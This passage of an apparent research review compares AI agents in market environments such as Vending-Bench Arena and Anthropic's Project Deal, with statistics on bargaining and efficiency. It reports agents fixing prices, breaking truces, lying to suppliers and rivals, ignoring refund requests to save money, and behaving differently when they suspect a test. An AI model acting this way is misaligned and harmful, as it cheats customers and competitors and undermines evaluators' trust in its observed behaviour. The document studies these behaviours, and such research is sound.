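But when a customer ends up with the wrong meal, there are many more possible causes. The agent may have searched for the wrong words, contacted the wrong restaurants, failed to ask about live music or bought before the right restaurant replied. Two models can reach the same total welfare through different mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4's welfare, for example, fell from 1,800 to 600. Microsoft reports that it often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted and that it also stopped searching too early, but the welfare figures don't show how much each mistake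 contributed to the fall.

The program records which businesses appeared in the results, which ones the agent contacted and which sent proposals. For each failed purchase, a researcher could use these records to find the first step at which the best match dropped out. This would locate the mistake but not always explain it, because a poor search also leaves the agent with worse businesses to question.

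*BazaarBench* (2026), a newer environment, shows how to hold the earlier steps constant. It simulates a marketplace in which 100 agents buy and sell items for 30 days. The researchers save the state of the market, then switch the same 20 agents to each model they want to test, while the other 80 keep the original one. All the agents keep their possessions and histories, so each new model starts from the same position. Researchers could do something similar in Magentic Marketplace by saving a run just after the search results arrive and letting several models continue from there. The models would all start with the same list, so any difference in welfare would come from how they questioned businesses and chose among them.

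## Vending-Bench Arena: competing businesses over a simulated year

In Vending-Bench Arena, each AI agent runs a whole business for a simulated year and can email, trade with or undercut its rivals, whereas sellers in Magentic Marketplace can only wait for customers to contact them. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how AI models manage businesses, built the Arena on the single-player game described in its *Vending-Bench 2*.

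### A year with a vending machine

Each agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, which costs $2 a day to operate. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders stock by email, moves deliveries from storage into the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on those prices and on the season, the weather and the day of the week. Andon Labs also added difficulties inspired by the real machines it had run. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The game ends early for an agent that fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

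In the Arena, all the machines stand at the same location, and customers almost always choose the cheapest, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Agents can email each other, trade goods, send money and report a rival for unfair behaviour. Each agent's score is its own bank balance at the end of the year. Andon Labs' instructions for its test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to a page of notes titled *Andon Labs*.

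A year of the single-player game takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. In the Arena, thousands of decisions produce one final balance, and nobody knows the highest balance an agent could have reached, whereas in a sealed-bid auction a researcher can compare each bid with the best possible one. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and to its own predecessor, Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept the price of a Coke well above its rivals' even after sales stopped. Only the pricing mistake concerns competition, and a researcher can't separate its effect from the others' by looking at the final balance.

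### Cartels, refunds and balances

The site Claude World reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, into a price agreement. The price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, denied it months later in the simulation, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that urgently needed them. In the single-player game, Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 over five runs.

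In the June round, Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played five games against each other. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 finished behind both rivals, although it was the only agent to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. An agent outside a cartel can take customers from its members by charging slightly less, so Fable 5's agreements may have helped GPT-5.5. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 once refused a cartel in writing while privately planning to match its rivals' higher prices, which would not show up in a count of explicit agreements.

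In July, Claude Opus 5 played six games against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to TechFeed. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models but saw only human pseudonyms. At one point all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), who cites a TechCrunch report. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, GPT-5.6 Sol asked management to punish it. Management answered every report with the same automatic reply and never intervened.

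The agreement was fragile because an agent could gain so much by undercutting the others. Suppose customers want 90 bottles a day. At $2.15, each agent sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents each, or $19.50 a day. An agent that alone charges $2.14 can sell all 90 at a profit of 64 cents each, or $57.60 a day, if it has enough stock. Its profit nearly triples for as long as the others hold their price. In Calvano's two-seller game, the best undercut raises a seller's profit by only 22 percent.

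Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). An agent that joins more agreements has more to break, so a fair comparison would divide each count by the number of agreements the agent joined. Breaking a price agreement deceives rivals but, unlike making one, lowers prices for customers.

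Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. Its treatment of customers had little effect on its score, since matching GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds would have cost it about $108 more per game, or 1.5 percent of its final balance. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the single-player game, a figure TechRepublic mistakenly gives as its result in this competition.

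By September, the behaviour had changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four games in which none of the three agents colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it. All three models did deceive suppliers. In a single-player run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had paid the lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure in its text, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This excludes ordinary forgetting, which is common in such a long game.

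The table compares the average balances of five models in the two versions of the game.

| Model | Arena round | Single-player balance | Arena balance | Arena as share of single-player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July, six games | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July, six games | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September, four games | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
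| Claude Opus 5.5 | September, four games | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | September, four games | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |

All five models made less money with rivals nearby than alone, and their ranking changed in both rounds. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol when each played alone but finished slightly behind it in the Arena. Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 also changed places. Either change could reflect skill at competing or chance.

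### How much a few games can settle

The single-player leaderboard gives a margin of error for each model. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 ± $1,181, so the $245 difference is too small to rank one above the other. The gap of about $400 between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 in the July Arena is probably no more reliable.

In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. This is weak evidence that it was the best of the three agents, because if they were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of four games a third of the time. The final balances are stronger evidence, since GPT-6 Sol finished more than $2,400 ahead of both rivals in the Arena and almost $3,900 ahead of the closer of the two in the single-player game.

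The small number of games is a limitation, even though each one contains thousands of messages. An agent that finds a cheap supplier early may profit from it all year, and one early agreement can affect everyone's prices for months, so each game is a single observation of how those particular agents interact. Cost probably explains why there are so few games. Andon Labs puts the fees for one single-player year at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, so thirty such years with Opus 5.5 would cost more than $14,000. Other researchers can't easily add games, either. In May 2026, developers at elizaOS, an open-source project for building AI agents, found no public code that would run the benchmark and wrote their own version from Andon Labs' paper.

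Andon Labs acknowledges that five games are few for its claim that Fable 5 started every cartel. In its other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. These results also suggest that Fable 5 is more prone to forming cartels, but a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form them.

### More messages, more collusion

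Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to propose agreements and may explain some of its extra collusion. Andon Labs checked this by comparing the share of each model's emails that dealt with coordination, and Fable 5's share was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

Suppose Opus 4.8 sent 100 emails, 5 of them about coordination. If Fable 5 sent 600 emails and the same share were about coordination, that would be 30 emails. If the share were twice as high, it would be 60. In this example, sending more emails can account for a large part of the difference between the models, but not all of it.

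Even the rate may exaggerate the difference, because agents send more emails about a cartel after joining it. After Opus 4.8 joined one agreement, it confirmed the terms with both partners, and it frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they left the agreed price. A model that keeps writing to enforce its agreements will have a higher rate than one that makes the same agreements and then stops writing. Researchers could avoid this by counting only the first proposal to each rival. They could also limit every agent to the same number of emails, as Agrawal and colleagues did by allowing each seller one message per round.

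The total number of cartels matters more to a company that puts Fable 5 in charge of a shop, because the company also gets Fable 5's habit of writing to competitors. The rate corrected for contact is more useful for judging whether Fable 5 is more willing to collude once a conversation has begun.

Opponents also affect whether an agent colludes, which makes Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 hard to compare. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, but it faced GPT-5.6 Sol, which also proposed a price floor. Opus 5.5 joined none in its four games, where it faced two models that did not collude. The roughly thirty times Opus 5.5 rejected collusion in its reasoning are better evidence than these counts that it is less willing to collude. A direct test would enter the two models in separate games against the same rivals.

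### Agents that suspect a test

Models in the Arena often write that they are in a simulation, and this can make them behave better or worse. Fable 5 thought it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 wondered whether collusion might get it reported, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. On another occasion, it declined to collude because collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". An agent running a real shop would not have the excuse that its customers are simulated, but it might also stop fearing a hidden penalty in the game. Agents might therefore collude more or less in a real market than in the Arena.

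Awareness of the simulation doesn't fully explain the models' misconduct. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", yet later in the same run it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs' co-founder doubts that models reliably distinguish simulation from reality in a way that would restrain them, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. If he is right, misconduct in a simulation could carry over to real business.

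Claude Fable 5.2 went further and recognised the benchmark itself. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), drawing on Andon Labs' account, reports that in the single-player game the model recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and ranked only 12th. Suspicion may have made it too cautious, but we can't tell from its ranking. Some suspicion was justified, because the game contains dishonest suppliers.

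Researchers need to vary test awareness to measure its effect. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that elicits cheating. When the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Test awareness may have little effect on Fable 5.1's behaviour, or the model may have already identified the task as a likely test without the line. The results are very tentative, according to peralice, and the task was not a market. Andon Labs could add the same line to half of its Arena games and compare how often cartels form with and without it.

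Even good measurements of awareness are hard to use without such a comparison. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its own models, which look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal workings as well as in its writing. In 43 percent of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a choice, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

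### A shop with real customers

Real shops offer a partial check on the simulation. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. As in Vending-Bench, the agent had to choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic thought it nearly succeeded but failed in some curious ways. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven agent-run machines at AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000 (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). People still restocked the machines when an agent asked and paid for it.

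These shops can show whether the simulation includes the right practical problems, and Andon Labs used what it learned from them to design Vending-Bench 2. But Project Vend had a single agent and no competing machine, so it can't show whether the Arena's cartels would form in a real market. Andon Labs has since started a competition for real profit, described in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents come up with their own businesses. One business, which sold same-day funeral programs, had made two sales and lost $503. But a business selling funeral programs and one selling translations have few customers in common, so they have little reason to fix prices. Putting two real machines, run by different agents, in the same office would be a closer check on the Arena.

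## Project Deal: a controlled comparison in a market for real goods

For a week in December 2025, AI agents bought and sold the belongings of employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compares several runs of this market that used different models, a comparison that isn't possible in a shop with a single agent.

Claude interviewed each of the 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should bargain. Each volunteer's answers became their agent's instructions. One agent talked like an exasperated cowboy because its volunteer had asked for that. Everyone had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each volunteer a gift card for that amount, plus the value of their sales and minus the cost of their purchases.

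The agents met in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A program picked agents at random, and each in turn could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language and never consulted their owners. In the market whose deals were honored, they listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The owners then met and handed over the goods, and one of them received the same model of snowboard he already owned.

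### The same market four times

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an equal chance of running on Opus 4.5 or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants exchanged real goods based on only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, and didn't learn which it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

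Repeating the market solves a problem that arises whenever people own different things. Suppose one person lists popular items and would make nine deals with Opus or seven with Haiku, while another lists junk and would make four deals with Opus or two with Haiku. If the first happens to get Haiku and the second Opus, Haiku appears to win by seven deals to four. With two mixed markets, researchers can compare each person with themselves. Anthropic's analysis treats the number of deals that person i makes in market r as

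deals = a_i + b · Opus + noise

Here a_i covers everything about the person that stays the same in both markets, such as their goods and instructions. Opus is 1 if the person had Opus in that market and 0 if they had Haiku. Subtracting a person's result in one market from their result in the other removes a_i and leaves b, the effect of the model. Only people whose model changed between the markets provide direct evidence of b.

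The same subtraction works for goods. A folding bike in need of repair sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same human buyer and seller. The bike's value was the same in both markets, so it cancels out of the $27 difference. Human bargainers couldn't repeat a sale so cleanly because they would remember the first price, whereas the agents started each market afresh.

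### What the stronger model was worth

The table gives Anthropic's main estimates of the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The 95 percent intervals are approximations derived from the published p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value | Approximate interval |
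|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 | −0.2 to 13.5 points |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 | $0.30 to $5.10 more |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 | $0.50 to $4.40 less |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 | −0.27 to 0.70 |

People made about five deals each on average, counting both purchases and sales, so two more deals is a large difference. The price effects are large relative to the median price of $12, but their intervals are wide. The bike was an extreme case. Among the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). That p-value is probably too low, because it treats the items as independent although some may have had the same seller, and therefore the same agent.

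The two price estimates in the table come from an analysis of all 782 deals, which compares prices for the same item across the four markets. The all-Opus markets contain no difference between models, but they help to estimate each item's usual price. The analysis covers only completed deals, because only those have a price. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, some of their advantage came from choosing whom to deal with rather than from bargaining. Anthropic acknowledges that this could make the estimates too high.

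Average prices in the mixed markets also depended on who met whom:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |

The $5.55 gap between the first and last rows may not be entirely due to sending Haiku to buy from Opus, because the averages cover different items. Comparing like with like puts the buyer's disadvantage at only $2.45. The rest of the gap may be because Haiku's buyers chose more expensive things. Alternatively, a weak buyer may lose more against a strong seller than against a weak one, which the larger analysis can't detect because it assumes that the effects of the buyer's and seller's models simply add up.

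The goods and the owners' wishes were real in all four markets, but only the deals in the all-Opus market were carried out. Every deal Haiku made was therefore hypothetical, and nobody lost money by having it as their agent.

### When one person's deal is another's loss

Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences between people, but people can still affect each other's results. If an Opus agent sells a bike to someone who would otherwise have bought one from a Haiku agent, the Opus user gains a deal and the Haiku user loses one. Statisticians call this interference. Some of the two-deal advantage may therefore be deals taken from Haiku users, so a company that gave everyone the stronger model might not see two more deals per person.

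Suppose Haiku users average four deals in a mixed market and Opus users average six. The table shows two ways this could happen. In the first, Opus agents gain extra deals only by taking them from other agents. In the second, each Opus agent finds two deals that nobody would otherwise have made, and its trading partners also gain from them, whichever model they use.

| | Everyone has Haiku | Mixed: Haiku users | Mixed: Opus users | Everyone has Opus |
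|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus takes deals | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Opus finds new deals | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The mixed markets would look the same whether Opus took deals from other agents or found new ones, but moving everyone from Haiku to Opus would add no deals in the first case and four per person in the second. The all-Opus markets should therefore help to choose between the two explanations. If Opus only took deals, they would have about as many as the mixed markets, which averaged 182. If it only found new ones, they would have about 70 more. The all-Opus market that counted had 186 deals, which fits the first explanation. Subtracting the other three markets from the total of 782 leaves about 232 for the second all-Opus market, which is closer to the second explanation. These two markets had the same people, goods and models but differed by about 46 deals, so many more repetitions would be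 needed to settle the question. A market in which everyone had Haiku would also help, but Anthropic didn't run one.

An Opus agent sells an item for an estimated $2.68 more than a Haiku agent would, and the buyer pays the difference. If both sides use Opus, the estimated effects almost cancel, and the price is 23 cents higher than between two Haiku agents. Each person has a reason to want Opus, but on price alone the group gains nothing when everyone has it.

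### Tough instructions and fairness ratings

Some people told their agents to bargain hard, while one wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale or on prices. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After adjusting for those asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 (p = 0.275).

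Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but the data are less clear. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more (p = 0.778), with an interval from roughly $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so aggressive instructions could still save buyers as much as having Opus did. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, so the same person can't be compared under different instructions. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies did affect their agents' performance.

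A better test would give the same person's agent a tough instruction in one market and a gentle one in another. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which agents traded employees' books, came closer to this. The researchers re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

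The most widely quoted finding of Project Deal is that people with the weaker model didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was the midpoint and each end meant that the deal was unfair to one side. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Averages on this kind of scale can hide unfair deals, though. If the ends stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user who felt cheated on both a purchase and a sale would give one low score and one high score, which would average out to "fair".

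The survey also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus's. If 61 percent of all users preferred Opus's results, the same share as here, a survey of this size would detect that preference only about one time in six, so it was too small to show that people can't tell the difference. The advantage may well be hard to notice, since about $2.50 on each of five deals comes to about $13, and the goods differed from one market to the next.

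### One office and one developer

The volunteers worked for the company that made the agents and had to keep working with each other. They may therefore have set gentler limits than strangers on a classified-advertising site would, and been more forgiving of a strange purchase. Anthropic describes the project as a pilot with a self-selected group and says it didn't try to make the market especially competitive. These conditions don't undermine the comparison between models, because the same volunteers appear on both sides of it, but they make the size of the advantage in other settings uncertain.

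Both models also came from Anthropic, so the experiment can't show that stronger models bargain better in general. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between a model's size and how well it negotiates. It also found that most models closed more deals with opponents from their own series. In Smith's double auction, the smaller of two OpenAI models did better.

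Even the gap between the same two models can depend on the market. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents trade two resources, with both agents in a pair running on the same model. When each agent knew only how its partner ranked the resources, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved 98 percent of the possible gains and GPT-6 Luna 69 percent. When the agents knew each other's exact values, the figures were 91 and 79 percent, which narrowed the gap from 29 to 12 percentage points.

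Payment rules can have a similar effect. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a prediction market in which Claude agents bet on future events on people's behalf. Another agent supplied the market with news. When it earned money for new evidence, people represented by Claude Sonnet made 12.5 units more simulated profit per episode than those represented by Haiku. When it earned money for every report, including repeats, the difference fell to 2.9 units, with a margin of error that included zero. A different marketplace for used goods might likewise enlarge or remove Opus's advantage.

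### Why no one can calculate the best outcome

Smith could calculate the largest possible surplus in his first market from the 22 values and costs he had assigned. The same calculation for Project Deal would require over 34,000 values, because there were more than 500 items and 68 potential buyers for each. The interviews covered only the few things that people thought to mention.

The prices that people did mention may also not reflect what the items were worth to them. A seller may have guessed at a minimum price, and a buyer who said "up to $100" for a bike may have had a better bike in mind. An item's value can also depend on what else a person has, as the second snowboard shows. An experimenter who assigns values can rule out this dependence or write it into the payoffs, but it is easy to miss in a ten-minute interview.

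The $4,000 total measures the money that changed hands, so it doesn't show how much buyers and sellers gained. If the bike's owner would have accepted $30 and it was worth $80 to the buyer, the surplus is $50 whether the price is $38 or $65. The higher price only moves $27 from buyer to seller. If the bike was worth $50 to the buyer, the sales record is the same, but the surplus is $20 and the buyer loses $15 at the higher price.

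An agent can get more for its owner by reducing the deal's total gain. In one example from Erdogan and colleagues, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents reached the largest possible total gain when they knew only each other's rankings. When they knew each other's exact values, one pushed for better terms, and the total fell to 75 percent of the maximum. The researchers could see the loss because they had assigned the values, but in Project Deal the same behaviour would look like skilful bargaining.

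Project Swap supplied part of the missing benchmark by asking people for more information. Its 201 participants each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about their reading. They also ranked ten books, which let the researchers check the agents' choices. The agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61 percent of pairs of books, compared with 50 percent for guessing. According to Chen, Peng and colleagues, participants' outcomes scored 0.55 on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. The agents' imprecise knowledge of people's tastes explained 85 percent of the shortfall, or about 0.29. Everything else, including poor trading, explained about 0.05.

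Rankings still can't measure surplus in dollars. If a swap moves one reader from third choice to first and another from first to third, the changes in rank cancel out, even if the first reader badly wanted the book and the second hardly cared.

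## What the simple and the realistic environments show when compared

The table lists the eight environments roughly from most controlled to most realistic. "Free text" means anything agents write other than prices and choices.

| Environment | Agents | What researchers can adjust | Best outcome known? | Human baseline | Free text | Length of a run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
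| AucArena | 3 or 4 | Items, order, budgets, goals | Yes, each item's value | Four students | Private plans | 10 or 20 items | Value is always twice the starting price |
| Sealed-bid and clock auctions | Usually 3 | Payment rule, values, presentation | Yes, the best bid | Published experiments | Private plans | One sale, often repeated | Models may recall textbook answers |
| Smith's double auction | 22 | Values, costs, trading rules | Yes, price and surplus | Smith's class | None | 5 rounds of up to 300 turns | No random traders for comparison |
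| Double auction with messages | 6 or 10 | Messages, monitoring, pressure | Surplus, but not always one price | None | Messages | 8 or 30 rounds | High prices may not be collusion |
| Repeated pricing game | 2 to 8 | Demand, sellers, information, wording | Yes, Nash and joint-monopoly prices | None | Private notes, sometimes messages | Often 200 or 300 periods | High prices may come from poor exploration |
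| Magentic Marketplace | 132 or 400 | Search, number of results, descriptions | Yes, for every customer | None | Conversation | One shopping task per customer | A bad purchase has many possible causes |
| Vending-Bench Arena | 3 or 4 | Which models compete | No | None | Emails | A simulated year | Few games, each with one final balance |
| Project Deal | 69 | Each person's model | No | None | Conversation | About 180 to 230 deals | Nobody knows what the goods were worth |

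Most of the more realistic environments lack a known best outcome, but Magentic Marketplace shows that an environment can have one and still let agents converse freely, as long as the researcher assigns the values. Fewer environments, only three of the eight, have a human baseline.

### Price-fixing and wording

Sellers of the same goods could write to one another in three environments: the double auctions with messages, Anthropic's pricing games and Vending-Bench Arena. In all three, some sellers proposed fixing prices although nobody had told them to. Magentic Marketplace and Project Deal don't contradict this finding, because they offered little opportunity for price fixing. Businesses in Magentic Marketplace could not contact each other, and people in Project Deal mostly had different things to sell.

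The effects of these proposals varied much more. In Agrawal and colleagues' double auction, the price increase could have been due to chance, and in Vending-Bench Arena a seller broke an agreement as soon as it was made by undercutting the price by one cent. In pricing games, models often charged high prices without exchanging any messages. The evidence that models propose price-fixing is therefore stronger than the evidence that their proposals work. Whether agents propose it also depends on the model, since no agent colluded in the September round of Vending-Bench Arena.

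Vending-Bench Arena provides better evidence of such proposals than the double auctions do, because its agents also had stock and payments to write about.

Wording also affected how high GPT-4 set its prices in the pricing game and how accurately Claude Sonnet 5 bid in a second-price auction. But in Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no detectable effect on prices. These results are compatible because researchers in the simpler experiments changed only the wording, while Project Deal's volunteers chose their own instructions.

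### Smaller and larger models

Two other results look harder to reconcile. In Smith's double auction, markets of GPT-5.4 mini traders achieved more of the possible surplus than markets of the larger GPT-5.4, but in Project Deal, people did better with the larger of two Claude models.

However, Struski and colleagues measured how well a market of 22 identical traders worked, while Anthropic measured how much one agent gained for its owner in a market with agents of both kinds. Holding out for a better price may help a trader but harm the market. Researchers could test this by giving each model to half the traders in Smith's market, then swapping the models and running it again. If GPT-5.4 traders earned more individually but markets with more of them achieved less surplus, both findings would hold in the same market.

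The trading rules may matter as well. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, ran one small market under five sets of rules. Four buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades, with a surplus of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, and any price from 65 to 70 is competitive. Chupilkin kept the values, costs and basic instructions the same and changed only how agents traded:

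- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer, and the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers post final prices and each buyer picks one seller or passes. A posted-bid market reverses the roles.
- In the continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time, once per period, and can accept an offer or post one.
- In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each makes one proposal.

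The table shows allocative efficiency for each model and rule, averaged over ten markets of five periods. The last column gives the average number of trades per period across all four models.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% | 2.42 |
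| Posted offers | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Posted bids | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% | 1.91 |

In Chupilkin's experiments, GPT-5 beat its smaller version under every rule, including the double auction. Struski and colleagues found the opposite with a later pair of OpenAI models, but their traders could act many times in a round and used most of those turns to improve offers by a cent. Chupilkin's traders had one turn per period, so they could not stall the market this way. The smaller model's advantage in the later pair may therefore come from letting traders improve their offers in many small steps, though the different models could also explain it.

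The ranking of the other models depends heavily on the trading rule. Gemini was perfect in the call market and by far the worst in the double auction. Claude did much better in the double auction than in bilateral bargaining. Testing only one rule would give a misleading picture of both models.

### How much the rules explain

Average efficiency varied by 32 percentage points across the rules and 24 points across the models. Research on people also suggests that results depend on the experimental design. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) describes a study that randomly assigned thousands of people to different experimental designs, all testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The variation between designs was about 1.6 times the average sampling error.

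But some of the differences Chupilkin found would arise whatever the agents did. Random pairing limits what bilateral bargaining can achieve, because a buyer who values the unit at 100 may meet the seller with a cost of 85. If every pair that could profit traded, the average surplus would be 101.25, or 84 percent of the maximum. Gemini's 81 percent is therefore close to this limit, although it looks worse than GPT-5's 89 percent in the double auction. Posted offers are limited because buyers choose at the same time, so if all four pick the cheapest seller, only one gets a unit. A separate benchmark for each trading rule would show how much of the lost surplus comes from the agents' decisions.

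The number of trades also helps to explain the losses. The best two trades produce 115 of the possible 120 in surplus. The double auction averaged more than two trades but only 86 in surplus, so the wrong traders must often have traded. The posted-price markets had fewer trades, but each trade created more than 50 in surplus on average, compared with about 35 in the double auction.

Prices also changed with the rules. Buyers received 84 percent of the surplus when sellers posted prices, but only 14 percent when buyers posted them. The side that posted usually made generous offers. When buyers posted, prices were well above the competitive range even though sellers could not communicate, so even the choice of who posts prices can produce what looks like collusion.

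### The case for simple environments

Smith's argument for simple experiments rests on what he called parallelism. He wrote in 1980 that laboratory results also apply elsewhere "where similar ceteris paribus conditions prevail", meaning where other relevant conditions are similar. He applied the term to the astronomer Harlow Shapley's suggestion that the same physical laws hold everywhere. Astronomers could not experiment on stars, but they could apply what physicists had learned about gases and motion in small laboratories.

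Smith had two answers to the complaint that an experiment is unrealistic. If the theory being tested leaves out the same feature as the experiment, the complaint applies equally to the theory. And if no field data suggest that behaviour differs outside the laboratory, the complaint is speculation.

Smith also pointed out that an unrealistic experiment can explain something about real markets. In experiments by Fouraker and Siegel, two or three people sold identical products, and prices tended towards the competitive level. Few real markets have so few sellers of identical goods, and Smith suggested that this is because such competition is unprofitable, which gives firms a strong reason to differentiate their products. The experiments also offer a rough human comparison for Bichler and colleagues' pricing game, in which language models could keep the price of identical products above the competitive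 level.

Simple experiments are also cheap to repeat. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o for less than $400 in total. One simulated year of Vending-Bench with Claude Opus 5.5 costs more than that, although the two models also differ in price.

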